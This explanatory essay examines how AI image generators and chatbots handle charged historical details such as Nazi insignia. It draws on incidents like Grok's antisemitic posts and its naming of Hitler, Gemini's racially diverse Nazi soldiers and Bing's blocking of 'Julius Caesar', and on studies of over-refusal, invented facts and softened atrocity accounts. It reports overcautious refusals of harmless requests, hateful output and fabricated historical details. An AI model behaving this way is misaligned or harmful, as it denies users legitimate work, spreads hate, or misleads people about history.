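Several recent generators use a language model as their text encoder, which reads the prompt together with hidden instructions and outputs numbers rather than new text. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested how much these instructions affect pictures of people. They scored the mix of genders, ages, ethnicities and appearances from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (completely skewed). The table shows the results for prompts that named only an occupation, such as "a botanist".

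| Setting | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No instructions | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| One fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Default instructions, user's prompt rewritten | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| New fairness instructions for each prompt | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Park and colleagues conclude that the default instructions strongly influence the output. But in the first two rows, removing the instructions lowered the skew by only about 0.01, which suggests a smaller effect. Most of the skew must come from elsewhere in the system. The wording of the instructions mattered more, since instructions tailored to each prompt reduced the skew while a single general one increased it. A general instruction to avoid offensive symbols could fail in the same way, so a developer would need to test it.

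The researchers also turned the encoder's numbers back into words and compared these with the pictures. The two agreed on people's characteristics 64 per cent of the time, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would agree by chance. If the words described a man 75 per cent of the time and the pictures independently showed one 75 per cent of the time, they would agree on gender 62.5 per cent of the time.

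### Grok names Hitler

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI changed Grok's published instructions. Czopek reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) that the new instructions were to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

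On July 8 Grok joined a thread about a troll account named Cindy Steinberg that had called children killed in floods in Texas "future fascists". Grok wrongly identified a person in a screenshot as Steinberg and commented on the surname with the antisemitic catchphrase "every damn time". When users asked what this meant, it replied that people with such surnames, "often Jewish", kept appearing in extreme left-wing activism.

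According to CBS News, a user only then asked Grok who from the 20th century was "best suited to deal with this problem". The chatbot named Adolf Hitler and defended the answer in a later post.

Grok's own posts in the thread had presented Jewish surnames as a pattern, and "this problem" in the question could easily refer to that. Hitler is an obvious answer to a question about who would "deal with" Jews, even for a model whose training data mentions other leaders far more often. Without the thread, the problem is undefined, and the question may look like an underspecified prompt that the model filled with a famous dictator.

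xAI responded that it was removing the posts and had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That explanation blames the conversation, whereas experts who spoke to Czopek pointed to the instructions and the training material. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, said that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond.

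The timing is consistent with the instructions having caused the answer, but doesn't prove that they did. Musk had announced on July 4 that xAI had "improved" Grok, so the instructions may not have been the only change. The case is therefore weak evidence about how often Hitler appears in Grok's training data, or about what Grok would have answered in a new conversation.

In a clearer case two months earlier, in May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Baseball has no strong association with South African farm attacks, so an instruction explains those replies much better than frequency in the training data does.

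### Grok looks up its surname

The other July case involved a newer model, Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9. Users who asked for its surname sometimes got the answer "MechaHitler". In an explanation that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on July 15, xAI said that Grok had no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

The meme began when the previous version of Grok embraced that name in the earlier incident. Those posts were only a day old when Grok 4 came out, so its training data could hardly have contained many copies of the meme. Grok 4 instead found it through web search and used the older model's output as evidence about itself.

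xAI fixed this by changing the instructions. For questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, the new text said that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and told the model to avoid searching. The company later added "even when asked". It also dealt with a related problem, in which Grok searched for Musk's or xAI's views when users asked what it thought, by telling it to rely on independent analysis.

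*Salience* is how readily a referent comes up for a given cue, whatever the cause. The surname case is a salience effect, because the question left a detail unspecified and the system took it from the most prominent search result. The answer reveals little about the training data, but it does show how a system can choose a charged referent without anyone steering it towards one. In the Hitler case, the thread and possibly the instructions had already steered the answer towards a charged referent.

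xAI's fix also covers only questions about Grok itself. If a user asked for the nickname of an obscure politician, a search could still return an insult that went viral the day before.

### How to find the cause

A developer can locate the source of a charged detail by changing one part of the system at a time and repeating the same request:

1. Log the rewritten prompt. If it describes a swastika, the generator was following its text. If it doesn't, look for words that suggest one, just as a red cap and moustache can still produce Mario after a rewriter has removed the name.
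2. Give the generator the original prompt with rewriting turned off, then give it the rewritten prompt directly.
3. Switch off web search, or keep it on and replace the results with neutral ones.
4. Remove or change one hidden instruction at a time.
5. For a chatbot, ask the question in a new conversation without the earlier messages.
6. Count the pictures that the filter blocks as well as those that reach the user.

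Single runs aren't enough to compare settings, because the output varies by chance. If a change reduces the share of pictures with an emblem from 55 to 20 per cent, 100 pictures in each setting will show it clearly. A developer would need roughly 600 pictures in each setting to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 5 to 2 per cent.

Two causes may also work only together. For the Hitler answer, xAI could have tested the old and new instructions, each with and without the thread. If Grok named Hitler only with both the new instructions and the thread, removing either one would stop the answer, but neither alone would cause it. If Grok also named Hitler with the old instructions and no thread, that would be much better evidence of a default.

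Outside researchers can run most of these tests on open generators, as Huang and colleagues did, but commercial services limit what researchers can see. OpenAI returns the chat model's revised prompt in the `revised_prompt` field, but Huang and colleagues report that GPT-Image-1.5 rewrites prompts internally and doesn't return the result, so the prompt in that field may not be the final one. Ideogram returns its rewritten prompts, while Nano Banana does not.

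Google's Imagen once made the comparison easier. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, developers could turn the rewriter off, and the service returned the rewritten text for prompts under 30 words. But Google shut down this way of using Imagen on 30 June 2026, according to a software library's documentation on cljdoc. When a service neither shows the rewritten prompt nor lets users turn rewriting off, an unfinished sentence like Zhang's may still reveal added words, but only if the generator writes them into the picture.

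## Which historical details a prompt requires

Whether a swastika belongs on the soldier's tunic depends partly on history, so finding out which part of a system put it there doesn't settle the question. A *required* detail is one that the depiction would be false without. A *typical* detail was common at the time but not universal. An *optional* detail is one that an artist can leave out without making the depiction less accurate.

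A single picture can omit either a typical or an optional detail and still be accurate, so the difference shows only across many pictures. If a generator never draws a typical detail, its pictures as a group misrepresent the period, but it can always leave out an optional detail without misleading anyone.

| Prompt | Required | Typical | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a soldier" | somebody in military service | a uniform, a weapon | a country, a period, a national emblem |
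| "a German soldier in the 1940s" | clothes and equipment a German soldier could have had then | an eagle and swastika on the tunic or cap | medals, a flag, a particular battle |
| "a Nazi party rally in 1936" | swastikas, in any wide view | marching columns, a speaker's platform, Hitler | searchlights, a close-up of Hitler |
| "a Berlin street in 1936" | buildings, vehicles and clothes that existed by then | swastika flags on main streets in August | a flag on a side street in February |

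### The soldier's uniform

The prompt "a soldier" names no army, so it requires no emblem. Adding "German" and "1940s" implies a specific one, an eagle holding a swastika. The U.S. War Department's *Handbook on German Military Forces* (1945) places this national emblem on the right breast of the army's field and service coats and on the front of its caps. It gives the same breast position for air force coats. The chapter on clothing is online as ibiblio's *Uniforms, Insignia, and Individual Equipment*. The handbook is a wartime intelligence manual, so it may contain errors.

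Surviving uniforms match the manual. An Afrika Korps tunic at the Imperial War Museums has the emblem above the right breast pocket. The Australian War Memorial's *Tropical pattern olive cotton twill field tunic* describes an air force tunic that has no unit or rank insignia but still has the eagle and swastika.

The emblem was standard on the tunic, but not every picture of a soldier would show the tunic. The manual mentions no emblem on the army overcoat, which would cover the one on the tunic. German soldiers had an emblem on the left side of their helmets before the war, but by 1945 they no longer wore it. A picture of a soldier in a helmet and overcoat in 1945 could therefore probably omit the swastika and still be accurate. So could a picture of a man in his undershirt, or of a prisoner in 1946 whose captors had made him remove his badges.

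The swastika emblem is typical of pictures that fit the prompt, but only some of them require it. If a generator draws a wartime soldier from the front, in sharp focus and wearing a field tunic, the uniform is wrong without the emblem. A developer who wants fewer swastikas without making uniforms inaccurate could vary the clothes and the viewpoint instead of removing the emblem.

### A rally and a street in the same year

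The Nazi party held its 1936 rally in Nuremberg from 8 to 14 September. Schmitt (1936), in *The Party Rally of Honor*, describes three flags 24 metres long in one arena and red swastika flags against the pale stone of another, the Zeppelin Field. This official party account is propaganda and claims, for instance, that searchlights reached 150 kilometres into the sky. But the Nuremberg Municipal Museums' *Building the Nazi Party Rally Grounds* confirms that massed banners were part of the Zeppelin Field's design. A wide view of the grounds during the rally would be false without swastikas, but a close-up of one spectator's face wouldn't need them.

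Many other details depend on the day. According to Schmitt, 45,000 members of the Labour Service paraded on 10 September, and the Hitler Youth, the SA and SS, and the army paraded later. The searchlights formed a "dome of light" at a night-time ceremony for the party's political leaders. A picture that put the lights above the Labour Service at noon would look more like a Nazi rally but be less accurate. The same is true of a picture with the huge Congress Hall finished in the background, since builders had only recently started it and never completed it.

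The prompt "a Berlin street in 1936" names no month, though the month matters. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Nazi Olympics* describes Olympic flags and swastikas on monuments and houses during the Games of 1 to 16 August. The museum's photograph *Olympic and swastika flags in Berlin* shows one such street. Marty Glickman, an American sprinter who was there, recalled in a video by the museum that there was a swastika on "virtually every other banner". A press photograph of the avenue Unter den Linden, sold through Alamy, shows swastika flags and coats of arms above crowded pavements and a double-decker bus advertising cigarettes.

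But the regime had temporarily taken down most anti-Jewish signs before the visitors came. Gormly, writing for History.com, adds that these included signs barring Jews from park benches and swimming pools, and that the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer* was not sold on Berlin's streets during the Games. A bench with such a sign would probably be wrong for the first week of August, though it could be accurate for the spring.

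An accurate picture of Berlin in August 1936 can still mislead, because the tidy, festive street was what the Propaganda Ministry wanted foreigners to see. On 16 July the police had arrested some 600 Roma in and around Berlin and interned them on the edge of the city, where most tourists would not see them. A generator trained on press photographs of Berlin in 1936 may also have learned mainly from these weeks, because photographers had more reason to be there than in February. This is a guess about the training data, but if it is right, generated images would make the flags look like a more constant presence than they were.

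### What is true and what viewers recognise

*Accuracy* is whether a detail is true of the period, and *recognisability* is how easily viewers can tell from it what they are looking at. A detail can have one without the other. The eagle on the German soldier's breast is accurate, for example, but even during the war it was "often mistaken for an aviator's wings", according to the War Department's manual.

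A red swastika armband is much easier to recognise than the correct badge, but it belonged to the uniforms of Nazi party organisations, not to the German army's field uniform. If a developer tuned a generator on whether viewers thought its pictures looked like a 1940s German soldier, pictures with the armband could score better than pictures with the correct badge.

The black uniform of German tank crews causes the opposite problem. It had a metal death's head on each collar patch, as the manual describes. Many people today associate that symbol with the SS, so an accurate picture of an ordinary tank driver could make them think he was in the SS.

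Accuracy also applies to one picture at a time, so an accuracy check misses *over-representation*, where a true detail appears too often across many pictures. Suppose a fair selection of pictures of German soldiers would show the emblem 60 per cent of the time. Four pictures in a row would then all show it by chance 13 per cent of the time, which is unremarkable. Twenty in a row would all show it only about once in 27,000 tries, so a historian could find all twenty uniforms accurate and still object that the set shows the emblem too often.

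### How three generators draw the past

*Synthetic History* is unusual in measuring what image generators add when a prompt specifies little more than a date. Its prompts have the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]", with 100 activities, such as cooking dinner or listening to music, and ten periods. The periods are the five centuries from the 17th to the 21st and five decades of the 20th century. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell each generated ten pictures per prompt, 30,000 in total. All three are open models that newer generators have since surpassed.

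The first measure is visual style. The researchers trained a classifier on 6,400 artworks and photographs to distinguish drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs, and counted photographs with very little colour as monochrome. The classifier correctly labelled 89 per cent of the images it hadn't seen before. The table shows the most common style for each model and period, and its share of the images.

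| Period | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 Schnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | engraving, 93% | painting, 86% | painting, 88% |
| 18th century | engraving, 89% | painting, 79% | painting, 84% |
| 19th century | engraving, 61% | painting, 64% | painting, 58% |
| 20th century | no clear leader | photograph, 66% | photograph, 83% |
| 21st century | illustration, 83% | photograph, 94% | photograph, 84% |
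| 1910s | monochrome, 73% | monochrome, 82% | monochrome, 75% |
| 1930s | monochrome, 73% | monochrome, 79% | monochrome, 77% |
| 1950s | monochrome, 66% | monochrome, 54% | no clear leader |
| 1970s | no clear leader | photograph, 85% | photograph, 91% |
| 1990s | illustration, 50% | photograph, 96% | photograph, 95% |

None of these styles is a factual error. Most surviving photographs from the 1930s are black and white, and the generators copy them. This could matter considerably for charged subjects, because a grainy monochrome picture of a rally looks like evidence that somebody photographed a real event.

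The default was also hard to change. When the researchers asked SDXL for "a photorealistic image" and used "black and white image" as a negative prompt, engravings still made up 83 per cent of the pictures for the 17th century. For the 1930s, paintings rather than colour photographs replaced monochrome as the most common style, at 51 per cent.

The second measure is *anachronism*, something that doesn't belong in the period. For each prompt, GPT-4o listed modern objects that might wrongly appear and wrote a yes-or-no question about each. Three models that can read images then answered the questions by majority vote. They found headphones in images set in the 18th century, a vacuum cleaner in the 19th, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s.

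Stable Diffusion 3 had the most anachronisms, which appeared in 15 per cent of its pictures for the 17th and 18th centuries and 25 per cent for the 1930s. FLUX.1 Schnell's rate was 12 to 13 per cent across the centuries, and SDXL's stayed below 5 per cent. Some objects appeared almost every time the activity suggested them. In Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of somebody ironing in the 17th century, the ironing equipment was always too modern. The word "ironing" evidently affects how the iron looks much more than "17th century" does.

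The percentages are rough, and the method is better evidence that anachronisms occur than of how often they do. In a user study of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures, the automatic vote matched the majority of human judges 75 per cent of the time. The vote flagged an anachronism in about a fifth of the pictures. If the human judges did too, a program that always answered "no" would have matched them about 80 per cent of the time.

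SDXL had the fewest anachronisms and, for the two earliest centuries, the narrowest range of styles. Perhaps a model that imitates old engravings also copies the objects in them. If so, the imitation that makes SDXL's pictures of those centuries look alike also partly explains their accuracy.

The third measure compares the gender and race of the people shown with a historical baseline. A face classifier labelled the people, and GPT-4o estimated plausible percentages for each activity and period. For each group d, the over-representation is

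Over(d) = max(0, P(d) − E(d)),

where P(d) is the group's share in the pictures and E(d) is GPT-4o's estimate. Under-representation is the same difference in the other direction. FLUX.1 Schnell drew too many men even for cooking, where GPT-4o expected mostly women until the 20th century. SDXL's pictures for the 17th century showed 930 men and 70 women, while Stable Diffusion 3's for the 1950s showed 700 women and 300 men. White people were generally over-represented in the earlier periods.

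The baseline is the weakest part of the study because it comes from a language model, GPT-4o, and not from historical records. The researchers checked its estimates against published statistics for education, farming and work since the 19th century. The average error was 4.6 percentage points, but the error for Europe's share in the 19th century was 17 points. They had no figures on race, so they checked continents, which leaves the racial estimates untested.

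GPT-4o's instructions also asked for a worldwide estimate, although the prompts name no place. A picture of a Dutch cook fits "A person cooking dinner in the 17th century" as accurately as a picture of an Indian cook. The worldwide baseline is relevant only if someone has decided that the pictures should represent the whole world.

### Too many leaves on the column

Accuracy is easier to judge in a field with firm rules. In *Architecture inside the mirage*, Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026) gave five image tools 30 prompts for architectural styles and ornaments and collected four pictures per prompt from each, 600 in all. Two architectural historians marked every picture as accurate or inaccurate. Accuracy averaged 42 per cent, ranging from 32 per cent for Microsoft Image Generator to 52 per cent for Google's Imagen 3, though these differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance.

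The tools did better on well-known subjects, averaging 2.05 accurate pictures out of four for prompts that the researchers classed as common and 0.76 for rare ones. They also tended to get a whole set right or wrong. All four pictures were accurate in 31 per cent of the sets and none were accurate in 42 per cent, so asking for another picture often wouldn't have helped.

The clearest result concerns capitals, the carved tops of columns. A Corinthian capital is covered in acanthus leaves, an Ionic one has two large scrolls, and a Doric one is plain. The tools drew Corinthian capitals correctly 95 per cent of the time and the other two only 5 per cent of the time. About 60 per cent of the capitals meant to be Doric or Ionic looked more like Corinthian ones.

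A prompt can therefore require that a detail be absent. A Doric capital should have no leaves, and a German army tunic should have no party armband. Magrill and colleagues saw over-decoration throughout their collection, including Gothic Revival churches with too much tracery and modernist buildings with extra floors. If generators treat uniforms the same way, they would be more likely to add false insignia than to leave out real ones, but the researchers did not test uniforms.

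The tools made the pictures in January 2025, a year before the paper appeared, and newer generators may do better. The historians' criteria are also imperfect, since they date Carolingian architecture to the early fourth century, about 400 years before the Carolingians ruled. A model scored against such criteria could lose points for an accurate picture.

### Answers about atrocities in Ukraine

In text, the required details are often names, dates and numbers. Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026), in *High-Risk Memories?*, checked such details in answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. They asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard 74 questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and compared the 666 answers with a baseline drawn from the work of Western and Ukrainian historians.

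At best, about half the answers fully agreed with the baseline. Bard reached that level in English and Ukrainian, but the share fell to around 30 per cent or less for Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian. The chatbots again did better on the best-known subjects. Bard and ChatGPT answered about 70 per cent of the general questions on the Holocaust correctly in English. Answers about the massacre at Babyn Yar, near Kyiv, were usually right, but those about the 1941 killings in Lviv and Liubar were less reliable. The chatbots did worst on questions about atrocities against Ukrainians, and ChatGPT gave no fully correct answers to these in Ukrainian.

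Some answers were only partly wrong. ChatGPT put the number of Jews killed at Babyn Yar in September 1941 at 30,000 to 60,000, when the established figure is about 33,000. Others added false details that nobody had asked for. More than half of Bard's answers had at least one, such as a wrong date or a quotation from a witness who never existed. Bard also wrote that the Germans arrested Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader, because he refused to fight the Soviet Union. In fact, they arrested him after his movement proclaimed a Ukrainian state.

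The chatbots also added moral comments, which a factual answer does not require. These appeared in more than half of ChatGPT's answers in English and Russian and in 20 to 25 per cent of Bing Chat's. Bard condemned specific attacks on Poles in over 80 per cent of its English answers but only about a quarter as often in Russian. The English answers could therefore make the same massacre seem worse than the Russian answers do.

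Makhortykh and colleagues collected the answers in September 2023 but published the paper in 2026, so the figures describe outdated versions of the chatbots. They asked each question only once per chatbot and language, so they did not measure how much the answers vary by chance. They cite a 2025 audit of atrocity denial by Ulloa and others to support the claim that the language, the model and the event all affect the answer. Newer chatbots may still be weak on obscure events even if the percentages have changed, since the architecture test found a similar weakness with different tools and a different medium.

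This weakness could lead an image generator to add a charged detail that is both unrequested and false. The victims at Babyn Yar were shot at a ravine. A generator with little information about the massacre might add the watchtowers and striped uniforms of the concentration camps, as the architecture tools added Corinthian leaves. The picture would look familiar to most viewers but misrepresent how the victims died. Neither study tested this.

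### Whether accuracy settles the matter

Requiring historical accuracy prevents many mistakes, though it may not be enough on its own. If German soldiers wore the emblem, the model should draw it, and if they didn't, it should leave it out. This rule excludes the armband, the finished Congress Hall and the racially diverse Nazi soldiers that Google's Gemini drew in 2024. It also nearly settles whether to show swastikas at the 1936 rally, because almost every accurate wide view contains them.

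The soldier prompt, by contrast, can be answered accurately with or without the emblem. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 pictures and a historian rejects 100 of them for errors. Of the remaining 900, 630 show the emblem and 270 don't, because the man is wearing an overcoat or has his back turned. The historian has no further reason to prefer either group. A generator that drew only from the 630 and one that drew only from the 270 would both score 100 per cent for accuracy, but users of the first would always see the emblem and users of the second never would.

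The best reply is that a generator should match how common historical details were, as well as the details themselves. If the emblem was visible on 60 per cent of soldiers at any given moment, 60 per cent of the pictures should show it. This rule would correct a generator that always or never shows the emblem, and it is a sensible check on large numbers of pictures.

But someone would have to know the proportion. Photographs are a poor substitute for a count, because soldiers posed in their best uniforms and the regime controlled much of what photographers published. It is also unclear what to count. The proportion could be of soldiers, of hours in a soldier's day or of surviving photographs, and each would give a different answer. For example, a man who wore his tunic for every portrait may have spent most of the winter in an overcoat.

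Even an exact count of how often German soldiers wore a visible swastika wouldn't determine whether a picture of one soldier should show it, since both versions are true to the period. The choice depends on the picture's purpose. A museum that wants to explain the uniform needs to show the front of the tunic, where the swastika appears. A publisher who wants a cover for a novel about a deserter may prefer a man in an overcoat, walking away.

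## What caution changes and what it costs

A picture of a German soldier can be accurate with or without a swastika, so a developer who wants to avoid offence can sometimes leave it out. Other kinds of caution have bigger drawbacks, because they make a picture false, change its subject or leave the user with no picture.

### Four cautious responses

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for a captioned picture of the Nazi party's 1936 rally. A wide view of the rally would be historically inaccurate without swastikas. A cautious system could respond to the request in four ways.

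| Response | What the teacher gets | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | an apology and no picture | there is nothing to show the class |
| Substitute | a crowd at some other political meeting | the picture answers a different request |
| Omit the detail | the Nuremberg grounds hung with plain red banners | the picture is false |
| Soften the language | an accurate picture captioned "a large gathering in 1930s Germany" | the caption hides who held the rally |

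Refusal is probably the most annoying of these outcomes, but at least the teacher knows about it. Pupils who have never seen a photograph of the rally could easily accept the plain red banners as accurate.

Some refusals give the user very little information. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 study of how language models refuse, collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72 per cent of them were identical. Newer models tend to vary their wording and give reasons, which could help the teacher work out what to change.

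OpenAI now uses substitution deliberately. According to its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the company trained the tool's thinking mode to turn requests that break its rules into safe ones. On prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, 6.7 per cent of thinking mode's pictures broke the rules before any filtering, compared with 22 per cent in the standard mode. The figures don't show how much of the original requests the safe versions kept.

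In an example of omission close to the soldier prompt, GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race* reports that Midjourney drew American and German soldiers from different wars without any swastikas. The cause could be a filter, the training data or later tuning. If any of the pictures clearly showed the front of a German soldier's field tunic from the Second World War, the missing swastika made the uniform inaccurate.

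### Gemini's German soldiers

In early February 2024, Google launched a feature in its Gemini app that generated pictures of people. Within three weeks, it became the best-known example of caution making historical pictures inaccurate.

The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) reports that the prompt "photo of a German soldier 1943" could return Black and Asian people in Nazi-like uniforms, and that a prompt for the pope could return a pope who wasn't white. Other images showed racially diverse Vikings and female popes. Jack Krawczyk, a product manager for Gemini, acknowledged the inaccuracies, and Google stopped the app from generating people.

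On 23 February Google published an explanation by a senior vice president, Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. It gives two causes:

- Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since somebody who asks for football players may want to see more than one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for prompts that clearly should not show a range.
- Over time, the model became far more cautious than Google intended. It mistook harmless prompts for sensitive ones and refused them.

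Raghavan doesn't explain how the tuning worked, though The Decoder suspected that Google was adding diversity terms to prompts. The tuning was meant to make pictures more inclusive, but it changed the soldiers' faces and left the Nazi-like uniforms in place. The resulting pictures offended more people than a picture of an ordinary German soldier would have.

The two causes also need different fixes. A developer could stop Gemini from drawing Black Wehrmacht soldiers by making it refuse every prompt about the war, but that would make the over-caution worse. A better fix would enable the model to detect when a prompt already determines who should appear.

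### Firefly and the female pope

Adobe's image generator Firefly showed a similar weakness in tests by Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*. Their benchmark, DivBench, has 20 prompts that leave gender and race open ("farmer"), 20 that fix the gender ("pope") and 20 that fix the race ("samurai"). Nine generators drew 100 pictures for each prompt, and an image-reading model labelled the people in them.

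The researchers scored the labels with two measures:

precision = correct labels / labels that appear

recall = correct labels / labels that could correctly appear

A generator that draws both men and women as popes has a precision of 0.5 for gender, because one of its two labels is wrong. A generator that draws only male farmers has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5, because it never shows a woman.

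Every generator except Firefly had high precision. Firefly had the highest recall and the highest combined score, which weights the two measures equally, so it ranked first overall even though it was the most likely to draw a female pope. That ranking might suit an advertising agency, but a textbook publisher would have good reason to reject it.

Some of the benchmark's answers are also debatable. It treats "emperor" as having a fixed gender, although women have ruled as emperor in China and Japan, and "olympic medal winner" as having a fixed race, although people of many races have won Olympic medals.

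Friedrich and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a language model stated which genders and origins would suit each subject. They took the majority answer from several attempts and added it to the prompt. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, this gave better precision and recall than either the unmodified generator or random changes to people's gender and race. A generator can therefore show more varied farmers without drawing female popes if the system first checks which variations suit the context.

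OpenAI tests for the same mistake with prompts such as "The founding fathers". Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that the people in the pictures matched expectations 97 per cent of the time for GPT-4o's image generator and 92 per cent for DALL·E 3. Like DivBench, this test covers only what people look like, so a picture of a German soldier could pass it with an invented badge.

### Julius Caesar and over-refusal

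404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* found that in September 2023 Microsoft's Bing Image Creator blocked the full names "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius", even in prompts such as "Julius Caesar petting a cat". "Caesar" and "Aurelius" worked on their own. The tool also blocked Hitler and Stalin, but it allowed Nero, Caligula, Genghis Khan and Vlad the Impaler.

The rule for blocking prompts is unknown, but it didn't track how violent the person had been. Microsoft said that its measured approach might block prompts that could be harmful "even if not perceived that way". 404 Media suggested that the tool might associate Caesar with paintings of his assassination, or that a flood of requests had triggered a defence against abuse. Nobody has confirmed either explanation.

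This is *over-refusal*, declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured it in *OVERT* across nine categories, including violence and discrimination. They had a language model write harmless image prompts that sound risky, then filtered out any that were harmful. They sampled 1,800 of the 4,600 remaining prompts for testing and had the language model turn that sample into 1,785 harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each system refused.

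| System | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| DALL·E 3, developer interface | 18.5 | 57.2 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 48.6 |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9 | 54.6 |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7 | 76.3 |

The refusal rates for harmless prompts are high partly because the researchers kept only prompts that another model often refused, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users are refused.

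Cheng and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between safety and usefulness. Across systems and categories, safer handling of harmful prompts went with more refusals of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. Through the developer interface, though, DALL·E 3 refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1-Pro, so a better filter can improve both rates. On illegal activities, FLUX1.1-Pro refused a larger share of the harmless prompts (72.5 per cent) than of the harmful ones (58.4 per cent).

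Rewording a prompt can avoid a refusal, but it sometimes changes the request. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite the harmless prompts about illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 3 per cent of them, down from 74 per cent. However, only 44 per cent of the rewrites kept the original meaning, so many users would have received a different image from the one they asked for.

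OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o's image generator show that an extra layer of caution can prevent more unsafe output but also lead to more refusals of harmless requests. One set had 1,266 human-written prompts about violent, abusive or hateful pictures. With filters alone, the system avoided unsafe output 91.4 per cent of the time and over-refusal 91.7 per cent. When the chat model could also refuse, it avoided unsafe output 95.2 per cent of the time, but over-refusal only 79.5 per cent.

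On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, the same change lowered the over-refusal score only from 99.6 to 99.3 per cent. Most users would never notice the change, but someone making a series of pictures about the Third Reich might notice it constantly, because more of their prompts would resemble the difficult set.

### What newer tools do

OpenAI's current tool seems more likely to draw something safe than to refuse. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports results for the main model, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures.

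| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The zero for extremism is limited evidence of safety, because the percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. A "safe picture" could be a substitution, an omission or an educational picture that kept the symbol, and the figures don't separate these. Unlike the 2025 document, the new one gives no over-refusal score, so it doesn't show whether the tool has become better at drawing legitimate pictures of Nazi history.

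Reports on how cautious Google's image tools are have been mixed since the Gemini episode. In a November 2025 test described in *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel*, Ricker (2025) easily got pictures of a second gunman at the assassination of John F. Kennedy and of Mickey Mouse flying a plane into the Twin Towers. On Google's developer forum, the user Ivan_Muraviev complained in *Problem with restoring old photographs* that most of the century-old photographs of people and old buildings they tried to restore failed a check for sensitive material. This user reached Nano Banana mostly through another company's platform, which may have added its own checks.

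Both are anecdotes, but together they suggest that a tool can be too permissive and too strict at the same time. No one seems to have published a test of how the newest tools handle plain requests such as "photo of a German soldier 1943".

### Softened language and "Holocaust vibe"

Language models can be cautious without refusing anything. Todd Presner's research group at the University of California, Los Angeles, reports in a chapter of *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026) that language models often describe well-documented events accurately. But the models also leave out important information at random, avoid politically charged terms and turn atrocities into hopeful stories with a moral. Their answers contain stock phrases such as "humanity's darkest chapter" and "beacon of hope".

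Presner's group calls the result "Holocaust vibe", meaning an account that feels right but is accurate only by coincidence. In an invented example, softening turns "German SS and police units shot about 33,000 Jews at Babyn Yar in September 1941" into "Many Jews lost their lives near Kyiv in 1941". Both sentences are true, but the softened one omits the killers, the method, the number and the exact place. Vague wording is particularly awkward for this subject because Nazi officials used it too, as when they called deportation to the death camps "resettlement".

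The chapter summarises the group's earlier research without giving counts, so it doesn't show how common softening is. The cause is also uncertain. Safety training could teach a model to avoid charged terms, but the group attributes softening mostly to language models' tendency to produce whatever is statistically typical. If that is right, loosening the safety rules would not bring back the missing detail.

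The variation in moral comments is hard to explain by any deliberate rule. In the audit of answers about wartime atrocities in Ukraine, Makhortykh and colleagues found that ChatGPT added a moral comment to roughly half its answers on a topic, but to all its English answers about atrocities against Ukrainians.

In *The Mnemonic Paradox*, Makhortykh uses "routine Holocaust distortion", a term developed with Elizaveta Kuznetsova, for misrepresentations that nobody asked for and that come from the technology itself, for example from a chatbot's tendency to make things up. Ordinary requests can trigger them, so a filter that looks for Holocaust deniers would miss them. The invented witness quotation from the audit is an example, and it shows that caution causes only part of the problem.

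A fair number of people could come across such errors. In a 2025 survey by Makhortykh and Victoria Vziatysheva, 18.6 per cent of 1,000 American respondents and 12.7 per cent of 1,000 German respondents had used chatbots to get information about the Holocaust.

Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden of the University of Sussex said at a conference in Bucharest in October 2024 that strict safeguards in image generators made Holocaust-related pictures hard to produce. In *AI, Holocaust Distortion and Education*, she calls this partly a relief, since it stops people from simply imagining the Holocaust. But she warns that if people come to rely on these tools every day and the Holocaust is invisible in them, it could fade from public consciousness. This is a prediction, and the tools have changed since 2024.

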